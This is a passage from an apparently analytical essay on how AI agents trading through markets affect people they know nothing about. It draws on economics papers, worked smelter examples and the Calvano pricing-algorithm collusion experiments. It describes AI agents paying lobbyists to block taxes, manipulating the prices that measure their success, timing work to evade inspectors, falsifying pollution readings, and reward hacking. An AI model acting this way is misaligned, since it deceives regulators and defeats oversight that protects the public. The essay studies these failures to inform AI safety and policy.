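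The proof doesn't establish that the losses are large or that an agent's unpriced effects are usually harmful. For example, an agent that made fire extinguishers cheaper would reduce insured losses and benefit people it had never dealt with. Greenwald and Stiglitz acknowledge that most of their examples contain a single imperfection, and that their simple policy advice would not hold in a model with many. They leave aside whether a real government would choose the right taxes.

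### A better search behind the same interface

Suppose a more capable agent takes over the smelter, with the same market interface and the same goal, and finds a process that costs 10*q* + *q*²/2 but does $60 of harm per tonne instead of $30. The agent makes 90 tonnes and its profit rises to $4,050. The harm reaches $5,400, so the social surplus falls to −$1,350, and everyone together would be better off if the smelter closed.

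The harm has grown by $3,000 for two reasons. The 80 tonnes the smelter was already making are now dirtier to produce, which adds $2,400. Each tonne is also cheaper to make, so the agent produces ten more, which adds $600. An agent that had to pay for the harm would reject the new process, because it yields a surplus of at most $450, at 30 tonnes, compared with $1,250 for the old process at 50 tonnes.

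The agent was trying to lower the smelter's costs, not to hurt anyone. It could do this by using fewer resources, for example by burning less fuel per tonne, or by shifting a cost onto people who cannot charge for it, for example by removing a filter that costs $5 a tonne to run and prevents $20 of harm. Both appear in the accounts as a saving. A weak agent may overlook the second kind, or copy what other smelters do. A stronger one examines more processes, so it is more likely to find savings that impose unpriced costs on others.

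Better search would not always add harm. If the new process had the same low cost but was much cleaner, doing only $10 of harm per tonne, the same pursuit of profit would help the neighbours.

| Process | Output (tonnes) | Profit | Harm to neighbours | Social surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 20*q* + *q*²/2, harm $30 a tonne | 80 | $3,200 | $2,400 | $800 |
| Cheaper and dirtier: 10*q* + *q*²/2, harm $60 a tonne | 90 | $4,050 | $5,400 | −$1,350 |
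| Cheaper and cleaner: 10*q* + *q*²/2, harm $10 a tonne | 90 | $4,050 | $900 | $3,150 |

A slightly cleaner process might not reduce total harm, because the agent expands its output when costs fall. If the new process did $28 of harm a tonne, each tonne would be cleaner than before, but 90 tonnes would do $2,520 of harm, more than the original $2,400. Total harm falls only if the new process does less than about $26.70 of harm a tonne. Social surplus rises as long as the harm stays below about $36 a tonne, because the extra profit then outweighs any extra harm from the smoke, although the neighbours receive none of that profit.

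How a stronger search affects the neighbours therefore depends on how cost and harm are related among the processes it can find. Cheaper processes tend to be cleaner where pollution comes from wasted fuel or metal, and dirtier where preventing pollution takes extra equipment or labour. If cost and harm are unrelated, searching longer does not make the chosen process dirtier per tonne on average, but the smelter still produces more. The agent earns $4,050 from either of the new processes in the table, so its market interface gives it no reason to prefer the clean one.

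## Theory: whether an agent that trades stays ignorant and small

The smelter's agent found a better process without learning anything about the people downwind. An agent under pressure to earn more can also improve by learning things that prices leave out, or by growing until its own trades move the price. The knowledge limit may therefore not last, even for an agent that only trades.

### Why someone has to know more than the price

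Hayek's manager could ignore the flooded mine because the price of tin had already risen, but somebody had to learn about the flood first and trade on it. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, asked how such people earn a return on what they spend to find out. If prices revealed everything anyone knew, a trader who paid for information would do no better than one who read the price for free, so nobody would pay. But if nobody paid, prices would contain no information and the first trader to buy some would profit, so neither situation can last.

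Suppose tin will cost $36 a kilo next year if the mine stays shut and $24 if it reopens. The two outcomes are equally likely, and today's price is $30. An engineer charges $50,000 for a report that establishes which will happen. If the mine will stay shut, a trading house that learns this first and buys 100 tonnes gains $6 a kilo, or $600,000. As more houses buy the report, their orders push today's price up to $35.80. The next house would gain only 20 cents a kilo, or $20,000, which is less than the report costs.

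In the model, random changes in supply keep the market going. A trader who sees a high price cannot tell whether informed buyers know something or whether little happens to be on sale, so informed traders keep part of their advantage. Let *n* be the variance in the asset's return that research can predict, divided by the variance it cannot. Let *k* be the cost of research, *a* the traders' aversion to risk, and *ρ* the correlation between the price and what informed traders know. When some traders pay for research and others don't, the share of the informed traders' knowledge that the price fails to reveal is

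$$1-\rho^2=\frac{e^{2ak}-1}{n}$$

With *n* = 1 and *ak* = 0.05, the price hides about 10.5 per cent. If research costs four times as much, it hides about 49 per cent. The formula does not include randomness in supply, because more randomness makes research more profitable, which attracts just enough extra informed traders to cancel the effect.

This result weakens the knowledge claim less than it may seem to. The traders in the model start out identical, and in equilibrium the informed do no better than the uninformed once they have paid for their research, so a can-maker that only reads prices loses nothing by it. An agent has a reason to learn more if it can do so more cheaply than its rivals. An AI system that could get the engineer's answer from satellite images for $500 would still profit at a price of $35.80. Once its rivals had the same tool, the price would reveal more and the advantage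 would disappear.

Grossman and Stiglitz also cast doubt on the first welfare theorem's assumption that markets are complete. Each new market adds a price that uninformed traders can learn from. A futures market in tin could reveal so much that nobody would pay the engineer. If there is a market for every contingency, the model has no equilibrium. They could prove their claims only for one example, with particular assumptions about risk and probability, but the conflict between spreading information and rewarding people for finding it doesn't depend on those details.

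### What a large agent gains from modelling others

A price-taker has no use for knowing how customers would respond to a higher price, because it cannot charge one. A seller with market power can. Raising the price earns it more on each sale but loses some sales, and at the most profitable price the two effects balance. This gives the markup rule

$$\frac{p-c}{p}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where *p* is the price, *c* is the cost of making one more unit, and *ε* is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one per cent. If *ε* = 4, a quarter of the price is markup, so a can that costs 60 cents to make sells for 80 cents.

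Suppose the elasticity is 4 at every price and buyers would take 100 million cans a year at 60 cents. At 80 cents they take 31.6 million. The firm earns $6.33 million, but buyers are $11.56 million worse off than they would be if cans sold at cost. Nobody gains the remaining $5.23 million that buyers lose. The firm pays for its tin and labour but not for this loss, so the cost form of the impact claim fails here even if every input and all pollution are correctly priced.

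The agent also needs to know *ε*, which is not on any price list. If it believed that *ε* was 2, it would charge $1.20, sell 6.25 million cans and earn $3.75 million, or 41 per cent less. It could find a better price by trial and error, as pricing algorithms do. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in their review, *An Economy of AI Agents*, that such algorithms can learn to collude. The agent could instead model its customers and rivals to predict, for example, whether a rival would match a price cut the same day, in which case the cut would win few customers.

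Dubé and Misra (2023), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, measured what this kind of knowledge is worth to a real seller. They ran a randomised pricing experiment and used machine learning to set prices for individual customers. Using the seller's unused market power raised profit by 55 per cent, and personalising prices raised expected profit by a further 19 per cent. Personalisation left customers worse off overall, although more than 60 per cent of them benefited. The larger gain came without personalised prices, so a seller can profit a great deal from fairly crude knowledge of its customers.

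A large buyer has a similar reason to learn. A program that bought for all five hundred can-makers and treated prices as fixed would push the substitute metal up to $27 a kilo. Suppose each metal's price changes in proportion to the amount switched. A program that knew how its buying moved prices would keep using tin for 6,250 of the 50,000 tonnes. Tin would then cost $28.25 a kilo and the substitute $26.75, and the can-makers' total bill would be about $3.1 million lower. But other users value that tin at least $1 a kilo more than the metal that could replace it, so they would lose more than the can-makers saved. To find this strategy, the program would need to know things about mines and other metal users that a single can-maker could ignore.

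### What money can buy

An agent with a bank account can buy more than tin. Arbital's robotic driver hired a person, and such an agent can hire engineers, rent computing power to run more copies of itself, or buy advertising that changes what people want. The people it hires can see and do things that it cannot. It can also buy the knowledge its interface left out, such as the engineer's report on the mine.

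An agent can also buy influence. Suppose the smelter's town considered a tax of $30 a tonne, equal to the harm from the smoke. The tax would cut the agent's profit from $3,200 to $1,250, so the agent would gain by preventing it for anything less than $1,950. If a lobbyist could reliably do that for $1,000, hiring him would look as sensible as buying a cheaper furnace. The agent would not need to understand the town council itself, because it could rely on the lobbyist's knowledge.

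In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) expect concentrated wealth to bring this kind of power. They cite Gilens and Page (2014), who found that US policy appears to follow the wishes of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. This evidence is about human organisations, and a correlation doesn't show how much another million dollars would change policy. But an AI agent could seek influence in the same way, by hiring the same lobbyists.

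How far money extends an agent's reach depends on what the agent is allowed to buy. A purchasing program that can order only from a list of ten metals cannot hire a lobbyist, however large its budget. This limit comes from the list, which the designers had to write, and relying on prices would not have had the same effect.

### What keeps most firms local

Competition leaves most firms little money to spend on influence. If a can-maker's rivals sell almost identical cans, *ε* might be 20, and by the markup rule its price would then exceed its cost by only 5 per cent of the price. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI shoppers with lower search costs would make sellers compete harder.

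Specialisation is another restraint. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999) that futurists imagine machines and colonies as far more self-sufficient than they are likely to be. Trade between specialists made the modern world rich, and groups that trade have stayed far ahead of small isolated groups, even as the isolated groups became more capable. He therefore doubted that one group with a sudden advance in AI would outgrow everyone else. He also expected software to stay specialised for a long time, which looks less convincing now that a single language model can answer questions on most subjects.

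Hanson developed the argument in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, published in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results secret, and then enters most industries at costs nobody can match. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few big ones.

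He listed several things that narrow a leader's advantage: suppliers share in its gains, rivals copy what they can learn of its methods, different products suit different niches, and antitrust authorities can step in. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but thought the most important factor was how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability to improve. He believed this was why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. They disagreed about whether an AI firm's advantages would build up faster than they spread to others. Engelbart's failure cannot settle this, because people still had to make the improvements.

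Even if Hanson is right, specialisation limits what a firm can do alone but does not necessarily limit its effects. A firm that made only can lids and bought everything else could still supply every can-maker in the world. The usual limits on a firm's size may also weaken. Hadfield and Koh point out that economists explain these limits largely by human failings, such as slow communication and a dislike of work. AI agents can share information almost instantly, and designers may be able to build them not to shirk. A firm could also use data from its production to improve every copy of its agents at once, which could keep lowering its costs as it grew.

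### Whether AI can collect local knowledge

Hayek had a deeper reason to expect decisions to stay local. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, and the people who have it may be unable to put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. If nobody can collect it, a large agent will always be at a disadvantage compared with the person on the spot.

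Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask what happens if AI can collect it. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés. The managers and headquarters each decide how much effort to invest, and whoever owns the cafés has a stronger reason to invest. Let *λ* be the number by which central coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, and *α* the fraction of the uncoordinated value that a manager could still obtain without headquarters. If all the relevant knowledge can move to headquarters, central ownership is certain to create more value when

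$$\lambda>1+3\alpha$$

If *α* is 0.2, coordination has to raise the value of effort by more than 60 per cent. But if the managers cannot pass on what they know, headquarters gains nothing from owning the cafés and its ownership weakens the managers' incentive, so local ownership is better, as Hayek concluded.

Headquarters must also be able to process what it receives. With *N* cafés, of which it can handle *K*, the condition becomes

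$$\lambda>\frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

For 100 cafés and the same *α*, *λ* must exceed about 2.4 if headquarters can handle 50 of them, but only 1.2 if it can handle them all. AI could therefore favour central control both by recording local knowledge and by processing more of it. The model assumes that every combination of cafés gains equally from coordination, which is unlikely. Centralising ownership can also be worthwhile even when the condition fails.

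Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find signs of this change in retailing. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. The four largest firms' share of US retail sales has risen from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. The rise is consistent with their argument, but most of it came before today's AI, and they acknowledge that past trends may not predict what more powerful systems will do.

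Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* argues against them. It describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks to extend a loan. A record of the meeting might include the words and the accounts but leave out the handshake and the pauses, because somebody has to decide what to record. Other knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts. For example, Akio Morita launched Sony's Walkman in 1979, although surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record.

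The argument from tacit knowledge has been wrong before. Polanyi thought that no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill, and self-driving cars now work well. Cosmos Institute acknowledges this but considers driving much easier than interpreting people's intentions. The Walkman is a better example, since no database could have shown whether people would buy it. But it supports the value of experiment, and a large company run by AI could also launch products and see what sells. Both examples are most persuasive as arguments against replacing markets altogether. An agent needs much less knowledge to outgrow its rivals, as long as it knows more than they do.

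### When prices stop reflecting what people want

Hayek's reply also works only if prices reflect what people want. Hadfield and Koh consider AI agents that shop for their owners but misunderstand their preferences. The agents' errors cancel out if each buyer is small and the errors are independent and average to zero. Otherwise, prices may no longer reflect how much people want one thing compared with another.

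Suppose a million households each want 10 kilos of coffee a year, and every AI shopper buys one kilo too much or too little. If the errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, they typically add up to about 1,000 kilos, or 0.01 per cent of the total. If all the shoppers are copies of one model and make the same error, the total is wrong by a million kilos, or 10 per cent. When they buy too much, the price rises and growers plant more coffee than households want. The growers are following prices as Hayek described, but the information in those prices is wrong. Shared errors therefore weaken both the claim that a trading agent needs to know little and the claim that it affects little.

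Hadfield and Koh also report an extreme case from a 2023 model by Ely and Szentes, in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than others, and buyers cannot reliably tell them apart. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero while the economy keeps producing machines. This result depends on the machines being able to reproduce and on nobody being able to screen them. By contrast, in a model by Dai and Koh, mistakes by AI shoppers change demand in a way that lowers prices, which can leave consumers better off overall.

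A price can also mislead because an agent is trying to produce it. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns all available matter into paperclips. In one variant, the AI is told to make paperclips that cost one cent in the human economy, in the hope that it would then have to keep the economy going. But the AI needs a way to read the price. If it uses the last recorded sale, it can wait for a sale at one cent and then shut down the market so the price never changes again. If the rules require an active market, it can create trading programs that sell each other paperclips at one cent. Its designers could forbid it to control its own measure of success, but they would have to distinguish control from ordinary selling, which also affects the price.

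The usual defence is that manipulating a market is expensive. *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* argues this for prediction markets, where people bet on future events, because anyone who suspects manipulation can profit by betting the other way. Suppose paperclips cost two cents to make and normally sell for two cents. If the agent offered them at one cent, dealers would buy them to resell, and the agent would lose $100,000 a day if it sold 10 million daily. But if its reward depended only on the last price of the day, it could sell 10,000 in the final minute and lose only $100.

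An agent seeking profit would avoid both losses, but one whose goal was a price of one cent would accept them for as long as it could pay. The can-maker's purchasing program gains nothing from a false price, because it saves money only when someone delivers tin at the quoted price.

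## Theory: whether ignorance of harm makes an agent safer

An agent that reads only prices may never learn whom it harms. Whether that ignorance makes it safer depends on the kind of harm. Incidental harm is a by-product of pursuing a goal and does nothing to advance it, like the smelter's smoke. Instrumental harm is harm an agent causes because it helps reach the goal, such as deceiving a regulator. One test is whether the agent would do worse if the harm were removed. If every neighbour had a perfect air filter, the smelter would still earn its $3,200. But if the agent had avoided a tax by sending the town council false smoke readings, its profit would fall as soon as the council saw the true ones.

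An agent can harm people incidentally without knowing that they exist, but to plan a deception, it needs some idea of what people believe and what would change their minds. Ignorance therefore prevents most planned instrumental harm but not incidental harm.

Trial and error can still lead an ignorant agent to methods that work like a plan. Suppose the town fines the smelter $500 whenever an inspector measures too much smoke, and the inspectors work only by day. An agent that sees the fines in its accounts and experiments with its schedule will find that the furnace is cheaper to run at night, and so will evade the inspectors without any model of them. Ignorance protects better against schemes that need several coordinated steps, such as a campaign to change the law, because random trials are much less likely to produce them.

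### What an ignorant agent leaves to others

AI safety researchers have proposed deliberate ignorance as a defence against reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by a trick that defeats the purpose of its task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns its reward for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. One remedy the paper suggests is adversarial blinding, training an agent so that it cannot understand some part of its environment. An agent that cannot understand how its reward is calculated will find the reward harder to manipulate. A smelter's designers could try the same with regulation by keeping all news of the council out of the agent's data. The paper presents blinding as a preliminary idea and reports no test of it.

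An agent can also respond to harm it doesn't know about, provided someone else puts a price on it. If the town charged $30 a tonne, the smelter's agent would cut its output from 80 tonnes to 50, the best level for everyone together, without knowing what the charge was for.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a similar method for robots and other autonomous systems. The agent starts with no knowledge of its side effects and may never observe them. It receives a penalty proportional to their severity, learns to predict the penalty and revises its plan. Its main task still comes first, so the designer sets a "slack", the most performance on that task the agent may give up to reduce side effects.

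At the smelter, cutting output from 80 tonnes to *q* costs (80 − *q*)²/2 dollars of profit. With a slack of $200, the agent would cut output to 60 tonnes, and with $450 it would cut to 50. But it would use the whole slack whether each tonne did $1 of harm or $100. Stopping at 50 tonnes wastes a good deal of useful metal if the harm is $1 a tonne, while at $100 a tonne the smelter ought to close. Someone who knows the size of the harm has to set the slack, just as someone has to set the town's charge. Saisubramanian and colleagues also warn that the method does not suit safety-critical harms, because the task takes priority.

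If the agent does not know about a harm, other people therefore have to discover it, and they may have little reason to try. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, note that the operator of an AI system may be unaware of the harm it does and lack sufficient incentives to look. The law can weaken those incentives further. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people liable for harm they could not foresee. Suppose the smelter's owner would owe $2,400 in damages if she could have foreseen the harm and nothing if she could not. A $500 study of the smoke might then cost her $2,900 in total. A court that asked what a careful owner would have foreseen would reduce the advantage of not knowing.

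### What a blind agent cannot prevent

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues nearly the opposite, that an agent has to understand the value of everything in its environment relative to its objective, including things its reward ignores, to avoid side effects. This goes too far, because an agent can avoid a priced harm without understanding it, as the $30 charge shows. The claim is much closer to the truth where nobody has set a price.

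Amodei and colleagues explain why such gaps are common. In their example, a robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The reward does not depend on the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over if that helps even slightly. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but there are too many things like vases to list. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be bad on average, because the world already reflects people's preferences to some extent and disrupting it tends to make it worse. They give no measurements, and the presumption fits rooms better than economies, where side effects can also be beneficial, as when Pigou's private lamp lights the street.

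Some real machines have failed in this way. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust and locked into it. The makers discovered the problem only after selling the machines in Asia. In Boston, self-driving cars stopped for seagulls that would not move, until engineers added the knowledge that a car can startle them by edging forward. The cars already had a suitable goal, to avoid hitting things, so adding the missing fact was enough to solve the problem.

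An agent can see an effect without recognising it as harm. In another of their examples, a robot sees that it has scratched a wall but has no information that anyone minds. If the smelter's owner installed an air sensor, the agent would receive hourly sulphur readings but might treat them as irrelevant to profit.

Technical limits on side effects also depend on what the agent's model of the world includes. Amodei and colleagues consider penalizing an agent for how much the future it brings about differs from the one that would have followed had it stayed passive. If the smelter agent's model contains only prices, stocks of metal and a bank balance, the penalty will cover changes in those but not the smoke.

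They also consider penalising an agent's potential influence, using a measure called empowerment. If *A* is the agent's choice of actions and *S* is the later state of the world, empowerment is

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

where *I* is the amount of information, in bits, that the later state contains about the action, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose among its actions. Amodei and colleagues point out a flaw in this measure. An agent whose only control is a button that cuts power to a million homes can either press it or not, so its empowerment is at most one bit. The same is true of the program that chooses between two metals for all five hundred can-makers. A narrow channel of action puts no limit on the size of the effect at the other end.

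An agent that doesn't know what harm it causes also cannot report or repair it. Suppose part of the smelter's chimney cracks and the harm doubles to $60 a tonne, while the cost of making metal stays the same. The ignorant agent keeps making 80 tonnes, the harm rises from $2,400 to $4,800, and its records would not help an inspector work out when the problem began. An agent that tracked the smoke could give the inspector the date, even if its goal gave it no reason to reduce the harm.

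### Four agents at one smelter

We can compare the effects of knowledge and objective by putting four agents in charge of the original smelter. An ignorant agent doesn't know about the smoke. An indifferent agent knows about it but doesn't care. A considerate agent knows about it and counts the neighbours' losses as its own. A political agent is indifferent to the smoke but understands how the council works. The table shows what happens if the council does nothing and if it plans a tax of $30 a tonne.

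| Agent | Output, no tax planned | Social surplus | Output, tax planned | Social surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 80 tonnes | $800 | 50 tonnes | $1,250 |
| Informed but indifferent | 80 tonnes | $800 | 50 tonnes | $1,250 |
| Considerate | 50 tonnes | $1,250 | 50 tonnes | $1,250 |
| Political | 80 tonnes | $800 | 80 tonnes | −$200 |

Blocking the tax is worth up to $1,950 to the political agent. In the table, the $1,000 lobbyist is assumed to succeed, and his fee to equal the value of the other work he could have done. The considerate agent stays at 50 tonnes under the tax only if it treats the payment as money the town gains. If it counted both the harm and the tax as losses, it would stop at 20 tonnes, where the surplus is again only $800.

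Telling an indifferent agent about the smoke doesn't change what it does. Telling an agent that already counts other people's losses adds $450 to the surplus, because until it knows about the smoke it too would make 80 tonnes. When a tax is coming, giving an indifferent agent an understanding of politics reduces the surplus by $1,450. The value of knowledge therefore depends on the agent's objective. An ignorant agent does as well as a considerate one that knows about the smoke if the town's council measures and taxes the smoke, but $450 worse if the council does neither.

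In practice, designers may not be able to choose an agent's knowledge so precisely. Amodei and colleagues treat avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, and say they would really like agents to understand everyone else's interests and not harm them. This fits their blinding proposal only if designers can show the agent what people care about while hiding how people supervise it. But the public text used to train language models covers town councils as well as chest diseases. Even without that text, an agent that knew the neighbours well enough to predict what hurts them could probably work out whom they would complain to.

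### Filling the gaps in an objective

If designers can't keep the agent ignorant, they have to improve its objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that any objective designers write will have gaps, for the same reasons that contracts do. People cannot think of every possibility, and some terms cost too much to write or are impossible to enforce. Even a seemingly complete contract, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

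Contracts between people work anyway, because law and custom supply the missing terms. If the owner of the vase hires a woman to move boxes and pays her by the box, she will walk around the vase. She knows that she might have to pay for it or lose her job if she broke it, and she would feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need a similar ability to predict which actions a community would condemn, and must treat predicted condemnation as a loss. This solution rules out ignorance, since the agent has to know a great deal about the people around it.

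An agent that counts only the punishment it expects will break the vase when nobody is watching and may, like the political agent, pay to have the rule changed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want the agent to count the judgement itself, much as people can feel guilty about something nobody saw. They present this as a research programme and do not show how to train a system to weigh the judgement rather than the risk of getting caught.

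Norms can also be hard to apply, or may not exist. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients need urgently, the carrier may be right to break the vase. And if the smelter employs half the town, people may have no norm against its smoke. An agent that followed local norms perfectly would then still make 80 tonnes.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take a more modest lesson from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. When an employer can measure only part of a job, strong rewards for that part draw effort away from the rest. For example, mechanics who earn a bonus for each repair may tell customers they need repairs that they don't. A weaker reward for the measurable part may give better results overall. The smelter's owner could reward her agent for profit only up to $2,750, which it can earn by producing 50 tonnes. The agent would then lose no reward by stopping at 50 tonnes,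 but it would have no reason to stop there, because any output from 50 to 110 tonnes earns at least $2,750.

Korinek and Balwit ask whose objective the agent should have. They say a system has direct alignment if its goals are consistent with its operator's, and social alignment if they are consistent with the broader goals of society, including the welfare of everyone the system affects. The difference between the two is largely externalities. An ignorant agent that makes 80 tonnes for an owner who wants only profit has full direct alignment with her.

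They illustrate the distinction with Mark, who builds a system to keep people engaged on a social network and then finds that it increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed, the failure is one of direct alignment, because the system damaged something he cared about. If he does not change course, the failure is one of social alignment. The software and the harm are the same in both cases, but finding out makes Mark want a different system only if the harm dismays him. The value of knowing about a harm therefore depends on the goals of whoever knows, whether that is the operator or the agent.

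For operators who carry on, Korinek and Balwit suggest outside pressure such as social norms, laws and taxes. They propose impact assessments like those that governments require before building a motorway, and rules that apply to AI systems directly as well as to their operators. These measures give public bodies the knowledge of harm that an ignorant agent lacks, but an agent that understood politics would have reason to weaken them.

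Korinek and Balwit acknowledge that society often has no settled view for a system to follow. Nearly everyone in the smelter's town might prefer 80 tonnes with a sound chimney to 80 tonnes with a cracked one, while workers and neighbours disagree about whether 50 tonnes is better than 60. Social alignment, as Korinek and Balwit use the term, requires the agent to respect the agreement about the chimney and leaves the disagreement about output to politics.

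### Limiting how far ahead an agent plans

Designers could instead let an agent know a great deal but limit how far ahead it plans. The case for this is that the distant future is so hard to predict that extra intelligence adds less to a ten-year strategy than to the design of a bridge. If most of the value of AI comes from work that people can check as soon as it is finished, agents with short-term goals can provide most of that value. An agent that treats each task separately has no reason to accept a loss on one task for the sake of a later one. People who use many such agents might also be able to compete with an AI that plans for decades.

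Suppose the smelter calculates its profits annually and the tax would begin next year. An agent whose goal is this year's profit would lose $1,000 by hiring the lobbyist and gain nothing, so it would not try to influence the council even if it understood politics perfectly. A short horizon can prevent some instrumental harm even if the agent is not ignorant.

It does nothing about this year's smoke and can make delayed harm worse. The agent might run the furnace so hard that it fails in January, much as Pigou's tenant farmers wear out the soil near the end of a lease. The agent also still has a reason to deceive when the benefit is immediate, for example by falsifying today's smoke reading.

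Short-term training may not reliably produce agents with only short-term goals. An agent with a long-term aim could do well on every training task because good results help it survive until it can pursue that aim. Owners may also not want agents limited to short-term goals, since an agent that looked one year further ahead could save the smelter's owner up to $1,950. The argument from unpredictability is fairly convincing for a plan to run a whole economy, but much less so for lobbying, which may require only a good guess about how a few councillors will vote.

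### The comparison with companies

Companies already have wide effects while pursuing a narrow goal. The essay *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* accepts Hayek's point that prices coordinate production better than planners can, but argues that what customers will pay for is not quite the same as what is good for them. Its main example is the painkiller OxyContin, which Purdue Pharma marketed in the United States by playing down the risk of addiction.

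According to the essay, Purdue could not have done so much harm alone. Doctors prescribed the drug, pharmacies filled the prescriptions, and consultants at McKinsey suggested paying distributors a rebate for each customer who overdosed. They did not need to conspire, because each could profit from the same sales. The main Food and Drug Administration official responsible for approving the drug later went to work for Purdue.

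This case involves both kinds of harm. Misleading doctors about addiction was instrumental, because it helped sales. The overdose deaths were incidental, since Purdue gained nothing from them. Many patients chose the drug on the basis of false information, so the market was not simply giving people what they wanted. Purdue kept promoting OxyContin as evidence of addiction grew, so ignorance was not the main problem, and the company behaved more like the political agent than the ignorant one.

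The comparison between companies and AI has an important limit because companies employ people who can notice harm and object to it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe Google as an artificial agent too, and recall that its photo-tagging software labelled black people as gorillas. The software's objective didn't cover the insult, but Google had reasons to care about it, both because of its employees' and shareholders' ethics and because it could lose users and advertisers. Korinek and Balwit likewise argue that social norms affect a company only indirectly, through the people who work for it.

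Suppose twenty people work at the smelter, and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting a dangerous leak. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it is about 88 per cent. If twenty copies of one AI model replace them and all respond in the same way, the chance may be only 10 per cent. Real employees are less independent, because they watch what their colleagues do and worry about their jobs. Many people worked at Purdue and the firms around it, and their consciences did not stop the sales.

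The designer of an AI agent can try to choose its goal, whereas an employer has to work with the motives people bring to the job. The smelter's owner could ask for an agent that counts the $30 of harm in each tonne. But that agent would cost her $450 in profit, so unless someone makes her pay for the smoke, she has the same reason to refuse it as to avoid hiring a manager who worried about the neighbours.

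## Experiments with pricing algorithms that see only prices and profits

Economists have observed that pricing software in simulated markets can arrive at harmful methods that look planned through trial and error. The simplest programs observe only prices and their own profits, so the experiments come close to directly testing whether an agent can harm people it knows nothing about. Many of the simulated sellers reach supracompetitive prices, which are higher than competition would produce.

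### Two sellers and a table of numbers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two firms, each using its own pricing algorithm. The firms sell similar but not identical products that cost 1 to make, which we can call $1. If they charge *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the share of potential customers who buy from firm 1 is

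$$q_1=\frac{e^{(2-p_1)/\mu}}{e^{(2-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(2-p_2)/\mu}+1}$$

The 2 is each product's quality, the 1 in the denominator represents buying nothing, and *μ*, set at 0.25, measures how different the products are. In the single-period Nash equilibrium, where neither firm can earn more by changing only its own price, both charge about $1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about $1.92.

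Each algorithm chooses among 15 prices, from slightly below $1.47 to slightly above $1.92. It observes the two prices from the previous period and its own profit, but has no information about the demand formula or how its rival chooses.

The algorithms use Q-learning, a method of learning from rewards. Each keeps a table with a row for every possible pair of previous prices and a column for every price it could charge next, which makes 225 rows, 15 columns and 3,375 entries. The entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging price *a* after the pair of prices *s*. After each period the algorithm updates one entry:

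$$Q_{t+1}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi_t+\delta\max_{a'}Q_t(s',a')\right]$$

Here *π<sub>t</sub>* is the profit it has just earned, *s′* is the new pair of prices, and the last term contains the highest entry in the row for *s′*. The learning rate *α* is the weight on new information, and *δ* is the value of next period's profit relative to this period's. Suppose an entry is 6.00, the profit is 0.32 and the highest entry in the row for *s′* is 6.20. With *α* = 0.15 and *δ* = 0.95, the entry rises to 6.03.

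An algorithm that always chose the highest entry would never learn what other prices could earn. So each algorithm starts by choosing prices at random, then does so less and less often. In the main experiment, about 2 per cent of choices are still random after a million periods.

To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues define the profit gain

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

where *π̄* is the average profit per firm once the algorithms have settled, *π<sup>N</sup>* is the profit in the Nash equilibrium and *π<sup>M</sup>* is the profit under monopoly. In the main experiment, which they ran 1,000 times, the gain was 85 per cent. It stayed between 70 and 90 per cent across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and speed at which random choices fade, so it did not depend on one lucky setting. With three firms it was 64 per cent, and with four it was 56 per cent.

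When the two algorithms settled on the same price, it was most often $1.78. The demand formula implies that, for every 100 potential customers, moving from $1.47 to $1.78 makes buyers about $27.50 worse off per period and raises the firms' combined profit by about $20. Nobody gains the other $7.50, because about 11 fewer customers buy.

### What happens after a price cut

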